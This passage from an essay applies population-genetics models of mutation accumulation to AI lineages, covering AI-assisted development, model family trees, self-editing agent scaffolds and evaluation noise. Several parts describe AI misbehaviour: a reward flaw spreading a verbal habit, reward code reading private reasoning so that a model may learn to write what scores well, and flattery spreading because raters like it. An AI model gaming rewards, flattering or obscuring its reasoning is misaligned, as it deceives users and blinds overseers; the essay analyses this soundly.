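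If each gene instead comes from either parent at random, one child in 64 has no mutations, 34 per cent have fewer than the three that each parent had, and just as many have more. Recombination itself therefore removes no mutations. It produces some unusually good and some unusually bad genomes, and when the bad ones die out, their mutations disappear with them. Merging two AI models into one is a possible counterpart to recombination.

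Sexual reproduction makes a large difference even in small populations. *Mutation accumulation and fitness effects in hybridogenetic populations* reports simulations with 200 individuals and U = 0.3, in which each mutation reduced fitness by 10 per cent. After 8,000 generations, no mutation had reached fixation in the sexual populations. The asexual populations had all reached 100 mutations, the program's maximum, and their average fitness was 0.00003.

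Recombination can remove a mutation only before it reaches fixation. After that, both parents carry the mutation, so no exchange between them can produce a child without it. In the simulations, fixation followed soon after each click of the ratchet.

*Mutation accumulation in finite outbreeding and inbreeding populations* reports that John Maynard Smith's 1988 list of unsolved problems included how much recombination it takes to stop the ratchet. A buttercup, *Ranunculus auricomus*, provides evidence that a little is enough. It makes most of its seeds without fertilisation but some sexually. In *A little bit of sex prevents mutation accumulation*, Hodač, Klatt and colleagues (2019) tested 107 offspring of three mother plants with six genetic markers. Four offspring of the first plant, three of the second and none of the third were recombinant, an average of about 6 per cent. Because this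 estimate is based on only seven recombinants, the true rate could easily be half or twice that.

The team put this rate into a mathematical model that starts with a harmful mutation in every plant. In the model, recombination produces mutation-free plants within one generation. At a recombination rate of 5 per cent, plants with the mutation fall below 0.1 per cent of the population after 138 to 246 generations, depending on the strength of selection. At 6.1 per cent, the same formula gives 113 to 202 generations. Without recombination, the ratchet would click every 32 to 3,570 generations in a population of 1,000, depending on which published approximation one uses.

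Recovery is possible in the model because the plants have six copies of each chromosome. Every plant carries the mutation alongside intact copies of the gene, and sexual reproduction can produce offspring that inherit only the intact copies. Sexual development also includes a stage with half the usual number of chromosomes, when fewer intact copies can hide the damage. About 52 per cent of the developing female structures fail at this stage.

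The restored class is the prediction of a model that follows only one mutation at a time, but genetic data from related plants agree with it. An earlier study of the same group of buttercups found no sign of genome-wide mutation accumulation after about 80,000 years. Hodač and colleagues contrast this with *Oenothera*, the evening primroses, some of which have no effective recombination and show signs of accumulation.

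### Back mutation

A mutation can also exactly reverse an earlier one, but it has to hit the same DNA letter and change it to the right one of three alternatives. In a genome with a million letters that matter and U = 0.1, an individual with five harmful mutations has a chance of about one in six million of passing on a reversal to a given child. Reversals become more common as damage accumulates because there are more mutations to reverse. With 100 harmful mutations, the chance is one in 300,000.

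At some point the two directions must balance. Kimura's formula gives the position of the balance if mutations are rare enough to reach fixation one at a time. For a fault that lowers fitness by s, a reversal is e^(2Ns) times as likely to reach fixation as the fault was. Since harmful changes at an intact site are three times as common as exact reversals at a damaged one, the ratio of damaged to intact sites settles at

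3 × e^(−2Ns).

| Ns | Share of sites damaged at balance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 52% |
| 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.01% |

At Ns = 0, selection has no effect and the sequence ends up random, with one letter in four correct by chance. In a population of 1,000, a thousand sites with s = 0.001 would have about 290 faults at balance, which would reduce fitness by a quarter. Genomes have far more such sites, so exact reversals alone would leave vertebrates with hopelessly low fitness.

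### Compensatory and beneficial mutations

A mutation elsewhere in the genome can make up for an earlier one. For instance, a mutation that makes a protein less stable may do no harm once a second mutation stabilises the protein. Poon (2000), in *The evolution of the genetic load caused by recurrent mutation*, defines compensatory mutations as those that conceal the effect of another mutation in the same genome. There may be many mutations that compensate for a fault but only one that reverses it.

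R. A. Fisher's geometric model shows why compensation becomes easier as damage mounts. An organism has n traits, each with an ideal value, and its fitness falls as it moves away from the ideal. Mutations move the organism in random directions. Every mutation is harmful at the ideal point, but further away some lead back towards it, and the share that do approaches one half for very small mutations.

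Decay stops where harmful and compensatory fixations cancel out. If fitness at a distance d from the ideal is e^(−d²/2), the same reasoning as for back mutation gives an average fitness at balance of

[2N / (2N + 1)]^(n/2).

With 20 traits, the formula gives 61 per cent of the ideal for a population of 10, 95 per cent for 100 and 99.5 per cent for 1,000. It does not include the mutation rate, because a higher rate speeds up both kinds of fixation equally.

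In models with only harmful mutations, fitness eventually falls until the population goes extinct, as Whitlock, Griswold and Peters (2003) point out in *Compensating for the meltdown*. Poon found that including compensatory mutations qualitatively changes the conclusions about whether small populations die out. In the published version, co-written with Sarah Otto, the load settles at a level that is lower in larger populations, so only very small populations are in serious danger.

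Compensation restores fitness without removing the original fault. If a descendant loses the compensating change, or moves to an environment where that change no longer works, the fault lowers fitness again.

Improvements unrelated to the damage can also offset it. In the earlier example with N = 100, U = 0.001 and s = 0.008, fitness fell by about 3 per cent in 10,000 generations. Fixation of a single mutation with a 3 per cent advantage would make up for that. Such a mutation has about a 6 per cent chance of fixation, so around 17 would have to arise for every 1,000 harmful ones.

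Sidhartha Goyal and colleagues argued in 2012 that a balance of this kind can exist at any population size and mutation rate, and that a surprisingly small share of beneficial mutations is enough to maintain it. The share has to be larger when the ratchet is fast. Loewe and Lamatsch cite work on viruses suggesting that beneficial mutations become more common, relative to harmful ones, as fitness declines. If that holds generally, damaged lineages would be easier to stabilise than healthy ones.

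### When mutations do more harm together

Haigh's model assumes that each mutation lowers fitness by the same fraction. Geneticists call departures from this rule epistasis. With synergistic epistasis, each further mutation does more harm than the last, and the ratchet slows down as mutations accumulate.

The simulations with 200 individuals included two versions of this. In one, an individual with i mutations has fitness

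1 − 0.014i − 0.0112i².

The first mutation lowers fitness by 2.5 per cent and the sixth by 21 per cent. With U = 0.3, Haigh's formula gives the least-loaded class a usual size of far less than one individual at 2.5 per cent and about 48 at 21 per cent. The ratchet therefore turns quickly at first and almost stops once five mutations are fixed. All ten simulated asexual populations stopped there, with an average fitness of 0.48. The five fixed mutations reduce fitness to 0.65, and the ordinary mutation load accounts for the rest of the reduction.

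In the other version, up to seven mutations do no harm and an eighth is fatal. All the asexual populations fixed seven mutations, so any further mutation would kill its carrier. Their average fitness was still no lower than that of very large populations, so measuring fitness during the simulation would not have revealed that they had lost their safety margin.

Synergistic epistasis probably gives little protection in nature. Loewe and Lamatsch note that it can stop the decay only if the effects of mutations have a very specific distribution. If the effects vary widely, it can do almost nothing to slow the ratchet, because some new mutations are still mild enough to accumulate even after epistasis has made most of them harmful.

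### Drift robustness

Small populations can also end up with genomes that are less vulnerable to drift. For example, a population of 100 with U = 0.001 could occupy either of two fitness peaks of about equal height. On the first peak, each mutation lowers fitness by 1 per cent, and by Kimura's formula the population loses about 3 per cent of its fitness in 10,000 generations. On the second, each mutation lowers fitness by 10 per cent, so selection removes practically all of them and the population stays at the peak.

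Thomas LaBar and Christoph Adami tested this idea in 2017 with digital organisms like those used to demonstrate survival of the flattest. They found that genotypes from small populations had fewer possible mutations with small harmful effects than those from large populations, so they lost less fitness to drift. They called this property drift robustness.

LaBar and Adami concluded that drift robustness is not an adaptation. Small populations drift off fitness peaks where slightly harmful mutations are common, and they can maintain their fitness only on peaks where such mutations are rare. A lineage may therefore lose a lot of fitness before it reaches a peak it can hold, and there may be no such peak nearby.

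### The Amazon molly

The Amazon molly (*Poecilia formosa*), an all-female fish descended from a single cross between two sexual species, is a severe test of these models. Its eggs need sperm from a related species to start developing, but they normally expel the male's DNA, so daughters are clones of their mothers.

In 2008, Loewe and Lamatsch calculated how soon the ratchet should have driven the fish to extinction. The time depends heavily on the number of slightly harmful mutations per generation. For each mutation rate, the table gives the time to extinction at about the most dangerous value of s.

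| Slightly harmful mutations per generation | Shortest time to extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 300 years |
| 0.5 | 5,000 years |
| 0.1 | 50,000 years |
| 0.05 | 200,000 years |
| 0.01 | 3 million years |

The best estimate of the rate was 0.4, which means extinction within a few thousand years. Even a population of ten million would not have helped at rates that high. Yet genetic evidence puts the species' age at around 100,000 years, and its females carry about as many embryos as those of one of its parent species.

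Warren's team (2018) sequenced the fish's genome and found no widespread decay. Even the genes for making sperm were intact, although the species has no males. The team estimated that the lineage had lasted about 500,000 generations, based on a generation time of three to four months. The 2008 calculation had assumed one generation a year, so the new estimate made the lineage's survival harder to explain.

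One possible explanation was that eggs occasionally keep some of the male's DNA, which could replace damaged genes. The team found signs of such DNA in 5 of 19 fish, making up about 1 per cent of the genome. Adding this to the model increased the predicted time to extinction only slightly.

Researchers also found gene conversion in the Amazon molly, in which a cell overwrites a stretch of one chromosome with the matching stretch of its partner. The molly has two versions of each chromosome, one from each parent species. If one version of a gene has a harmful mutation, gene conversion can replace it with the intact version, or the reverse. Selection can then act on the difference between the resulting clones.

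In 2026, Ricemeyer, Schaefer and colleagues reconstructed the Amazon molly's two sets of chromosomes separately and compared them with those of its two parent species (*Gene conversion empowers natural selection in a clonal fish species*). The molly had accumulated mutations faster than its sexual relatives. But the ratio of protein-altering to silent changes, which should rise when selection weakens, was almost the same in all three species.

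Gene conversion had affected about 6 per cent of each fish's genome on average. The team identified 195,406 cases in which it had acted on a relatively recent mutation. It had restored the original version in 178,605 of them and spread the new one in 16,801, a ratio of 10.6 to 1.

A ratio that high need not come from selection alone, since the repair process or the method of identifying cases could favour one direction. The pattern by type of mutation is better evidence of selection, because a bias in the repair process would not be expected to depend on how much a mutation damages a protein. Gene conversion was most likely to have eliminated mutations that cut a protein short or scrambled it, and less likely to have eliminated those that changed or removed single amino acids.

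It is unclear whether gene conversion is enough to explain the fish's survival. Loewe and Lamatsch had concluded that even unlimited exchange between the molly's two chromosome sets would not stop the ratchet, because milder mutations would continue to accumulate. Warren found that gene conversion in the molly is about a hundred times rarer than in sexual species. The 2026 data show that gene conversion removes harmful mutations, so Loewe and Lamatsch's model either underestimated its effect or overestimated the damage. The model's mutation rate was extrapolated from other data. Beneficial mutations, which the model left out, may also have helped the fish survive.

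The gibel carp, another fish that can reproduce clonally, shows a similar pattern. It has three sets of chromosomes and shows evidence of gene conversion. *Comparative genome anatomy reveals evolutionary insights into a unique amphitriploid fish* reports not notably more gene-disabling mutations in the carp than in a sexual relative. By contrast, Warren mentions asexual water fleas that accumulate harmful mutations and whose lineages are very short-lived.

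### What every escape requires

Recombination and gene conversion can restore a gene only while an intact copy exists in another individual or on another chromosome. Back mutation needs no copy, but the old sequence must be only a few mutations away. Where neither is available, later beneficial mutations have to offset the loss, and they may restore fitness without restoring the lost function. Epistasis and drift robustness can only prevent further losses.

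The intact copy can come from storage instead of the living population. Zeyl's team revived an extinct yeast population from an early frozen sample. Software developers can also restore a stored version, but they first have to notice that something has gone wrong and know which version is sound.

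## What is inherited when AI systems help to build AI systems

How well stored versions protect an AI lineage depends on what each system passes on and who checks it. Both depend on how much of the development work AI systems now do.

### AI's share of the work in late 2026

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI help, as Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). If the old pace is 1 and the new pace about 2, AI help would add about 0.8 and everything else 0.2.

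The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders also cannot check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

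Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), by contrast, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research in the company's own laboratory, though some parts of the work were becoming automated while humans remained involved. Decrypt, a news site, reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of Google's production code but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A month later, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He was referring to AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. His remark is hard to reconcile with the report, which is the more careful source.

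Inheritance depends less on the speed of research than on who makes the changes. A company can let AI write most of its code without progressing any faster, as Google apparently did. The 88 per cent figure implies that AI made roughly one code change in eight without a person steering or contributing. A person who steered one of the other changes may not have read every line of it.

AI systems do not yet build their successors alone. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen reports early results from a test called InnovationEval, which suggest that AI cannot automate AI research. People and the previous systems therefore produce each generation together.

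### Six parts with different rules of inheritance

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds, and training adjusts them. A reward model scores another model's answers during training, so that the other model learns to produce answers with high scores. Written specifications set out how a model should behave. A scaffold is the ordinary program around a model that gives it tools, instructions and a way to work through long tasks.

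| Part | Copied or remade | What a "mutation" would be | Competing variants | Do lines mix? | Old versions kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Exact copy, which further training then changes; a new base model starts afresh | A harmful change during training, merging or compression | A few in a company, thousands among public models | Yes, by merging related models | Usually |
| Training code | Exact copy, then edits | A bug | Usually one main version | Yes, through shared code | Yes |
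| Data written by earlier models | Exact copies of stored files; fresh samples for new data | A false answer, a mannerism, a missing rare case | Many candidate answers per question | Yes, freely | Often |
| Reward models and tests | Exact copies of tests; reward models often retrained | A high score for a bad answer | Few | Sometimes, when developers combine scores | Usually, but old tests become too easy |
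| Written specifications | Exact copy of the text; each model learns its meaning anew | A badly worded rule, or a misreading | One official version at a time | Occasionally | Yes |
| Agent scaffolds | Exact copy, then edits, sometimes by the agent itself | A harmful edit | Many in automated searches, otherwise few | Yes | Yes, in searches with an archive |

The table describes usual practice. The column on variants is the least certain, because companies publish little about how many candidates they compare. Having few candidates matters less than having a small population does in biology, because developers can pick the best candidate instead of leaving survival partly to chance. But they can pick only as well as their tests rank the candidates.

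A new base model starts from random weights, so it has no parent in the strict sense. Any flaw that existed only in the previous model's weights disappears. But the flaw can return if the previous model wrote some of the new model's training data or judged its answers, even if the old weights have since been deleted.

Models can inherit flaws through training data that other models generate. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, cites cases in which models generated over 98 per cent of the data used for alignment, the stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. A small amount of flawed data may be enough to pass on a flaw. In other work that Gilestro cites, about 250 documents were enough to install a rare behaviour in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The documents had the same effect on the largest models as on the smallest,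 although the largest saw twenty times as much data. A filter that removes 99 per cent of 50,000 bad examples would still leave 500.

Tests and reward models differ from the other parts because they determine which variants of those parts survive. A bug in the training code may lower a test score and prompt someone to look for it, but a fault in the test itself produces no such signal. Developers can compare one test with another or with human judgement, but this is becoming more difficult. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that as the abilities that matter for AI research improve, they are getting harder to measure with METR's own tests.

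### Family trees of public models

The largest visible population of AI models is on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish them. It had more than three million models by 2026, according to Gilestro. Most were derived from a few foundation models in one of three ways. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model, distillation trains a model on another's output, and merging combines the weights of several models, usually by averaging them. Researchers have mapped the resulting family trees with methods that biologists use for species.

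Three million is a misleading figure for N. If most of the models descend from a few ancestors, a flaw in one of those ancestors may be present in hundreds of thousands of descendants. The flaw would then have reached what biologists call fixation in that part of the tree, and merging two of the descendants could not remove it. Someone would have to train it out or merge in a model from another family.

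Mixing between families is harder because averaging only makes sense if the two models have the same structure, so that each number in one has a counterpart in the other. Gilestro also found that lineages can lose the ability to merge when they have learned conflicting conventions, though not when they have only drifted apart. But any model can train on text from any other, so this is the easiest way for unrelated lines to exchange both useful traits and flaws.

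### Agents that edit their own code

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical for most real software, so recent systems use tests instead. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which coding agents repeatedly edit their own scaffolds while the underlying model's weights stay the same.

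The system keeps an archive of every agent it has produced, including each agent's source code and results on each programming task. At each step it either tests an existing agent on a new task or has one edit its own code to produce a child. It chooses the agent partly at random, favouring those with good results. When it selects a parent, it also counts the results of an agent's descendants, so an old agent with a mediocre score can start a new line if its descendants did well.

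There are three kinds of edit:

1. In clonal mutation, the agent examines one of its own failures and changes its code to avoid similar ones.
2. In reaction-norm mutation, it compares its attempts at two tasks and looks for a recurring weakness.
3. In cross-lineage hybridisation, it compares its attempt with that of an agent from another line on the same task.

Hybridisation resembles recombination, except that the agent that failed looks at what the other one did and writes its own version of the useful behaviour, rather than receiving the other's source code. An ability that one line has lost can therefore return from another, as in sexual reproduction, but the rewritten version may contain new mistakes.

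These edits are also far from random. Liu and colleagues analyse them with a model in which an agent has L settings, d of them wrong, and each task requires k settings to be right. The agent solves a task with probability

((L − d)/L)^k.

If 10 of the agent's 100 settings are wrong and each task depends on four settings, the agent solves 66 per cent of tasks. When it fails, at least one of those four is wrong, so a setting picked at random from them has a 29 per cent chance of being wrong, compared with 10 per cent for one picked from the whole program. A comparison that ruled out two correct settings among the four would roughly double the 29 per cent chance.

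The agent may then fail to repair the fault, and in the simulations an edit can also spoil a correct setting. Repair is still far more likely than back mutation, which had a chance of about one in six million per child in the earlier example. An agent that can see where it failed can look for the cause, so models without repair describe this kind of lineage poorly, at least for faults that make a task fail.

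In the experiments, evolving the scaffold alone raised the score of agents built on the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent on Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises. The evolved scaffold then reached 96.9 per cent with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A scaffold and any faults it has picked up can therefore remain in use after the model that wrote it is replaced.

The archive works like the frozen samples in the yeast and *E. coli* experiments, except that the search can return to an ancestor automatically. It does so based only on test results. If a line gets worse in a way that no task reveals, those results won't lead the search back to the sound ancestor, even though the archive still contains it.

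### A habit that spread through several models

OpenAI's 2026 post *Where the goblins came from* gives an unusually clear account of an inherited flaw. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The company traced much of this to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. The reward signal for that personality had tended to score answers higher when they contained creature words.

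The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but for two thirds of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI attributed the habit's spread beyond that personality to a feedback loop, in which the reward made the creatures more common in the model's answers and some of those answers went into the data for further training. GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause, and a search of its training data found many more mentions of goblins. OpenAI then removed the reward signal and filtered the data.

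In the table's terms, the flaw began in a reward signal and spread through data, which could have happened even if every file was copied perfectly. The habit did little harm, and people noticed it because "goblin" is an odd word to find in an answer about software. A slight tendency to overstate confidence could have spread the same way, but it would have been harder to find because there would have been no telltale word to search for.

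Anthropic disclosed a less visible case in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. A technical error gave the code that calculated rewards access to the model's private reasoning in about 8 per cent of episodes of reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model learns from scores. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Developers read a model's reasoning to check for signs of misbehaviour, but a model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to write whatever scores well. The flaw was in the training set-up, so training a new model did not remove it.

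Both cases show that a flaw can pass through several releases of a leading developer's models before anyone finds its source. Neither involved the kind of decay Muller's ratchet describes, because both companies found the cause and could correct it, and the affected models were in most respects better than their predecessors.

### Could copying itself go wrong?

The biologist Axel Kowald argued in 2015 that copying errors limit any self-replicating machine. Alien probes that built copies of themselves could cross the galaxy in a short time by cosmic standards, yet none seem to have reached the solar system. Kowald's explanation was that copying errors make them break down on the way.

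No machine builds its copies with perfect accuracy. A probe with faulty parts will build its own copies less accurately, so errors can lead to more errors. Greater accuracy could prevent this, but it takes resources that the probe could otherwise use to reproduce. Since accidents will destroy every probe sooner or later, beyond a certain point those resources are better used for reproduction. Kowald concluded that the best design for a probe always leads to an error catastrophe.

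This is a different catastrophe from Eigen's, in which accurate copies of the best sequence lose out to mutants. Here the copier itself deteriorates, a mechanism that Leslie Orgel proposed in 1963 for the protein-making machinery of cells, which consists partly of proteins. A simple calculation shows when it runs away. Suppose a share a of a machine's parts would be faulty even with a perfect builder, and each faulty part in the builder adds b faulty parts to the copy. If the builder has a share e of faulty parts, its copy has

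a + b × e.

With a = 0.1 per cent and b = 0.5, the share levels off at 0.2 per cent, but with b = 1.1 it reaches 44 per cent after 40 generations. Imperfect accuracy alone is therefore not enough to cause a catastrophe, and Kowald's conclusion depends on the claim that the best design has b above 1. Bacteria are a reason to doubt that claim for every replicator. They also have limited resources, short lives and imperfect parts, but they have been copying themselves for more than three billion years, with selection removing the worst copies.

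John von Neumann had shown in 1956 that unreliable parts can make up a reliable machine. His basic device takes a majority vote. Suppose three lines carry the same signal, and each is wrong with probability η (eta), independently of the others. The majority is wrong if at least two of them are, which has probability 3η² − 2η³. The component that counts the votes also fails, with probability ε (epsilon), so the output is wrong with probability

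ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If ε is 1 per cent and the incoming lines are wrong 5 per cent of the time, the output is wrong 1.7 per cent of the time. Another round of voting lowers this to 1.1 per cent, and it settles at about 1.03 per cent however long the computation runs. Without voting, a signal that passed through a hundred such components would be wrong 43 per cent of the time. Voting also has a threshold, because if the voting component fails more than one time in six, errors build up until the output is no better than a coin toss.

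A single output cannot be more reliable than the component that produces it. Von Neumann overcame this limit by sending each signal along a large bundle of lines and reading the bundle as a whole. With components that fail once in 200 operations, he calculated a failure rate of about 2.7 per cent for a bundle of 1,000 lines, and less than one in a billion for 10,000. Reliability improves roughly exponentially with the number of lines. This weakens Kowald's argument about resources, because a modest increase in resources makes the system far more accurate.

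Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman applied this kind of reasoning to advanced AI in a 2022 report on whether it could keep a society's values fixed for very long periods. They argued that digital error correction can preserve information almost perfectly, including the information that makes up an AI system.

A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each shows what this means in numbers. Assume, very pessimistically, that one bit in a million is wrong in every stored copy, and that a majority vote between copies decides each bit:

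| Copies | Chance that the majority is wrong, per bit | Expected wrong bits in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^(−6) | 16 million |
| 3 | 3 × 10^(−12) | 48 |
| 5 | 10^(−17) | 0.00016 |
| 7 | 3.5 × 10^(−23) | 0.0000000006 |

The last column gives U for pure copying if every wrong bit does harm. With five copies, Eigen's formula allows a length of about 10^15 bits, some sixty times the length of this model, even if the correct version is only 1 per cent better than its mutants. Real storage systems get similar protection from other error-correcting codes that need much less space.

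Computers can also check a finished copy against a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole original file, and copy the file again if the two don't match. A randomly damaged file has about a one in 10^77 chance of matching a good 256-bit checksum. A cell does some proofreading, but it cannot compare its finished genome with a stored original and start over.

Kowald's problem is therefore largely solved for AI systems. His argument is stronger for machines that must also manufacture their own hardware, because a worn tool, unlike a file, cannot be restored from a backup.

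### Errors enter when developers change something

All of these methods assume that errors occur independently in each copy. A majority vote can't correct a mistake that every copy shares, and a checksum only confirms that the copy matches the original, so error correction preserves any bug the original contains. The same applies to Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument, because a system that can keep good values intact for a very long time can also keep bad ones intact.

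New flaws in an AI lineage therefore come from redesign rather than copying. They enter when someone edits the code, retrains the weights, generates new data or rewrites a test. In Eigen's model, the number of errors grows with the length of the sequence, but in an AI lineage U grows with the number of changes and the share of them that introduce a flaw nobody catches. If a new model involved 10,000 changes and one in a thousand left such a flaw, U would be 10, however many weights the model had. Nobody has published a measurement of this rate.

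There is also no reason to expect the flaws to arise independently, as mutations do in Haigh's model. One AI system may make thousands of the changes, and if it misunderstands something, it can make the same mistake in many places. If successors had an average of ten new flaws each (U = 10) and the flaws were independent, only about one successor in 22,000 would have no new flaws. If the flaws instead came in groups of ten, with each group caused by a single misunderstanding, 37 per cent of successors would have no new flaws, even though the average would be the same.

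That would help developers who compare several candidates, provided the candidates have different misunderstandings. Candidates built by the same system may well have the same ones, and if that system also reviews the changes, it is likely to miss the mistakes for the same reason it made them. Redesign can also remove flaws deliberately, as the self-editing agents do, which is why Harris models it as a directed search rather than random mutation.

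## Flaws that the tests do not penalise

Biologists call a mutation harmful if it reduces an organism's number of surviving offspring, whereas an AI flaw is harmful if it misleads, endangers or fails people. Developers choose which variants to build on largely by test scores, so a flaw that doesn't change the scores has little effect on the system's fitness, however much damage it does in use.

### Four effects on the score

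The fate of a flaw depends on how it changes the score, and a different theory from biology applies in each case.

| Effect on the score | Example | What happens to the flaw | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large loss | A code change that makes training crash | Developers reject it almost every time | Purging |
| Small loss | A wrong answer to one question in 500 that the model used to get right | It often survives by luck | Nearly neutral drift |
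| No change | A dangerous answer to a very rare request | It accumulates as fast as it arises | Neutral accumulation |
| Gain | Flattery that human raters like | It spreads | Positive selection |

Purging is the removal of harmful variants by selection. Harris's extreme case is a program that has zero fitness because it crashes or runs out of time whenever it tries to design a successor. Milder flaws also disappear quickly. If two variants each answer 1,000 questions, and one gets 80 per cent right on average and the other 75, the worse one scores higher less than once in 250 comparisons. Such flaws keep arising, and developers have to discard the variants that carry them, but the flaws do not accumulate.

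Flaws that don't change the score accumulate. Suppose each candidate successor gains m of them on average. The scores contain no information about these flaws, so the winning candidate also has m new ones on average, whether developers compare two candidates or a thousand. After t generations, the lineage has gained m × t on average. Neutral mutations follow the same rule. Lenski's mutator bacteria lost many of their unused abilities in a similar way.

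Rare failures are the most worrying flaws of this kind. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that tests of increasingly complex AI systems will inevitably be "phenotypic", meaning they examine what a system does rather than how it works. This limits what developers can learn about rare catastrophic failures. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers has about a 1 per cent chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 answers. Developers would need to test about 300,000 answers for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A system that gave ten million answers a day would fail this way about a hundred times a day.

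A flaw can also raise the score, as when OpenAI's reward signal favoured answers that mentioned goblins. Selection then spreads the flaw as it would spread an improvement.

### Evaluation noise as drift

Chance largely determines whether a test penalises a flaw with a small effect on the score, because a test is only a sample of the questions that developers could have asked. Suppose two variants differ in a single flaw, and each answers its own set of 1,000 questions. On average, the variant without the flaw answers 80 per cent of questions correctly, and the variant with it answers 79.8 per cent. The flawed variant could still score higher if its questions happened to be easier.

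1. The variance of a single right-or-wrong answer is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The standard error of a score, which is the typical size of its random error, is therefore √(0.16/1,000), or about 1.3 points.
2. The two scores have independent errors, so the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, about 1.8 points.
3. The true difference of 0.2 points is only 0.11 standard errors. By the normal distribution, the flawed variant wins about 46 per cent of the time.

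A harmless change would win 50 per cent of the time, so developers keep this flaw 91 per cent as often as a harmless change. Kimura's formula gives the same ratio for a mutation that lowers fitness by 1 per cent in a population of ten. Comparing more candidates makes selection only slightly stronger. If one of ten candidates has the flaw, that candidate wins about 8 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent if the change were harmless.

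The losses add up. If developers judged 100 successive changes this way, and each change only introduced a flaw of this size, they would accept about 46 of them. The true score would fall by about 9 points, although no single comparison had given a clear warning. A comparison with the original version would reveal the loss, because 9 points is nearly five standard errors. Developers who keep old versions can therefore detect slow decay by testing against a much older version instead of the previous one, unless improvements have hidden the losses.

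Developers can also reduce the noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which arises because a model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Much of the data noise cancels if both variants answer the same questions, because neither gets an easier set. Averaging several answers to each question reduces the prediction noise.

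Wang found that, for many tests, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score. In the example, pairing would therefore reduce the standard error of the difference from 1.8 to 1.3 points.

| Test | Standard error of the difference | Flawed variant wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate questions for each variant | 1.8 points | 46% |
| 1,000 shared questions | 1.3 points | 44% |
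| 10,000 shared questions | 0.4 points | 31% |
| 1,000 shared questions, 36 answers to each | 0.3 points | 25% |
| 100,000 shared questions | 0.13 points | 6% |

The row with 36 answers assumes that data noise is a sixth as large as prediction noise. Wang measured that ratio on a test of software repairs, using two training runs that started from the same model. Averaging usually helps less when the models are less closely related.

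Pairing works best when the two variants give identical answers except where the flaw shows. The flawed variant could then never win, and it would tie only if none of the 1,000 questions exposed the flaw, which has a probability of about 14 per cent. Real models seldom come close to this ideal because their answers vary from one attempt to the next.

Test size has a role like that of population size (N) in genetics. Doubling a population halves the smallest disadvantage that selection can reliably act on, but halving the smallest loss that a test can reliably detect takes four times as many questions.

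Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for calculating in advance the smallest difference a test can reliably detect. Developers may still underestimate the noise. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing test results, a gap of 2 points on a few thousand questions is often within the noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Solomon Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60 per cent too small, which would make the true errors about 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones. If the extra noise affected each variant separately, the flawed variant in the first row of the table would win 47 or 48 per cent of the time.

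A larger, more precise test is safer only if it measures the right thing. Extra questions do not help against a flaw that none of them can expose, and repeating the same questions in every generation leaves the same gaps. Larger tests also strengthen selection for flaws that raise the score. A variant with a flaw that adds 0.2 points outscores an unflawed one 54 per cent of the time when the two answer separate sets of 1,000 questions, but 94 per cent of the time when both answer the same 100,000.

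### Harris's model of self-designing AI

In April 2026, Harris published a mathematical model of this gap between fitness and value to people. In the model, each program designs its successors instead of mutating at random, and the successors may have little in common with it. The number of possible programs that fit in a terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits, so Harris represents evolution as an infinite tree in which every step leads to a new program.

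What happens in the tree depends on the probability that a given program proposes a given successor and on each program's fitness. The probability depends on the program and is outside human control. Fitness is the amount of computing power that people allocate to a program's descendants. They can base the allocation on how well the programs do assigned tasks, or on their own judgement after talking to them. In each generation, a program's abundance is multiplied by its fitness and divided among its successors according to their probabilities.

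Fitness need not rise under these rules. The change in average fitness from one generation to the next is

(variance of fitness) / (average fitness) + (average change from parent to child),

where parents with more offspring count for more in the last term. The part that comes from selection is never negative, but the part that comes from redesign can be. Suppose half the programs have fitness 1 and half have fitness 2. The average is 1.5, and selection alone would raise it to 1.67. If the children are on average 0.2 less fit than their parents, it falls to 1.47 instead. In the simplest case, each program has exactly one possible successor, and every successor is less fit than its parent. Selection then has nothing to choose from, and fitness can fall all the way to zero.

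### Lineage exponents

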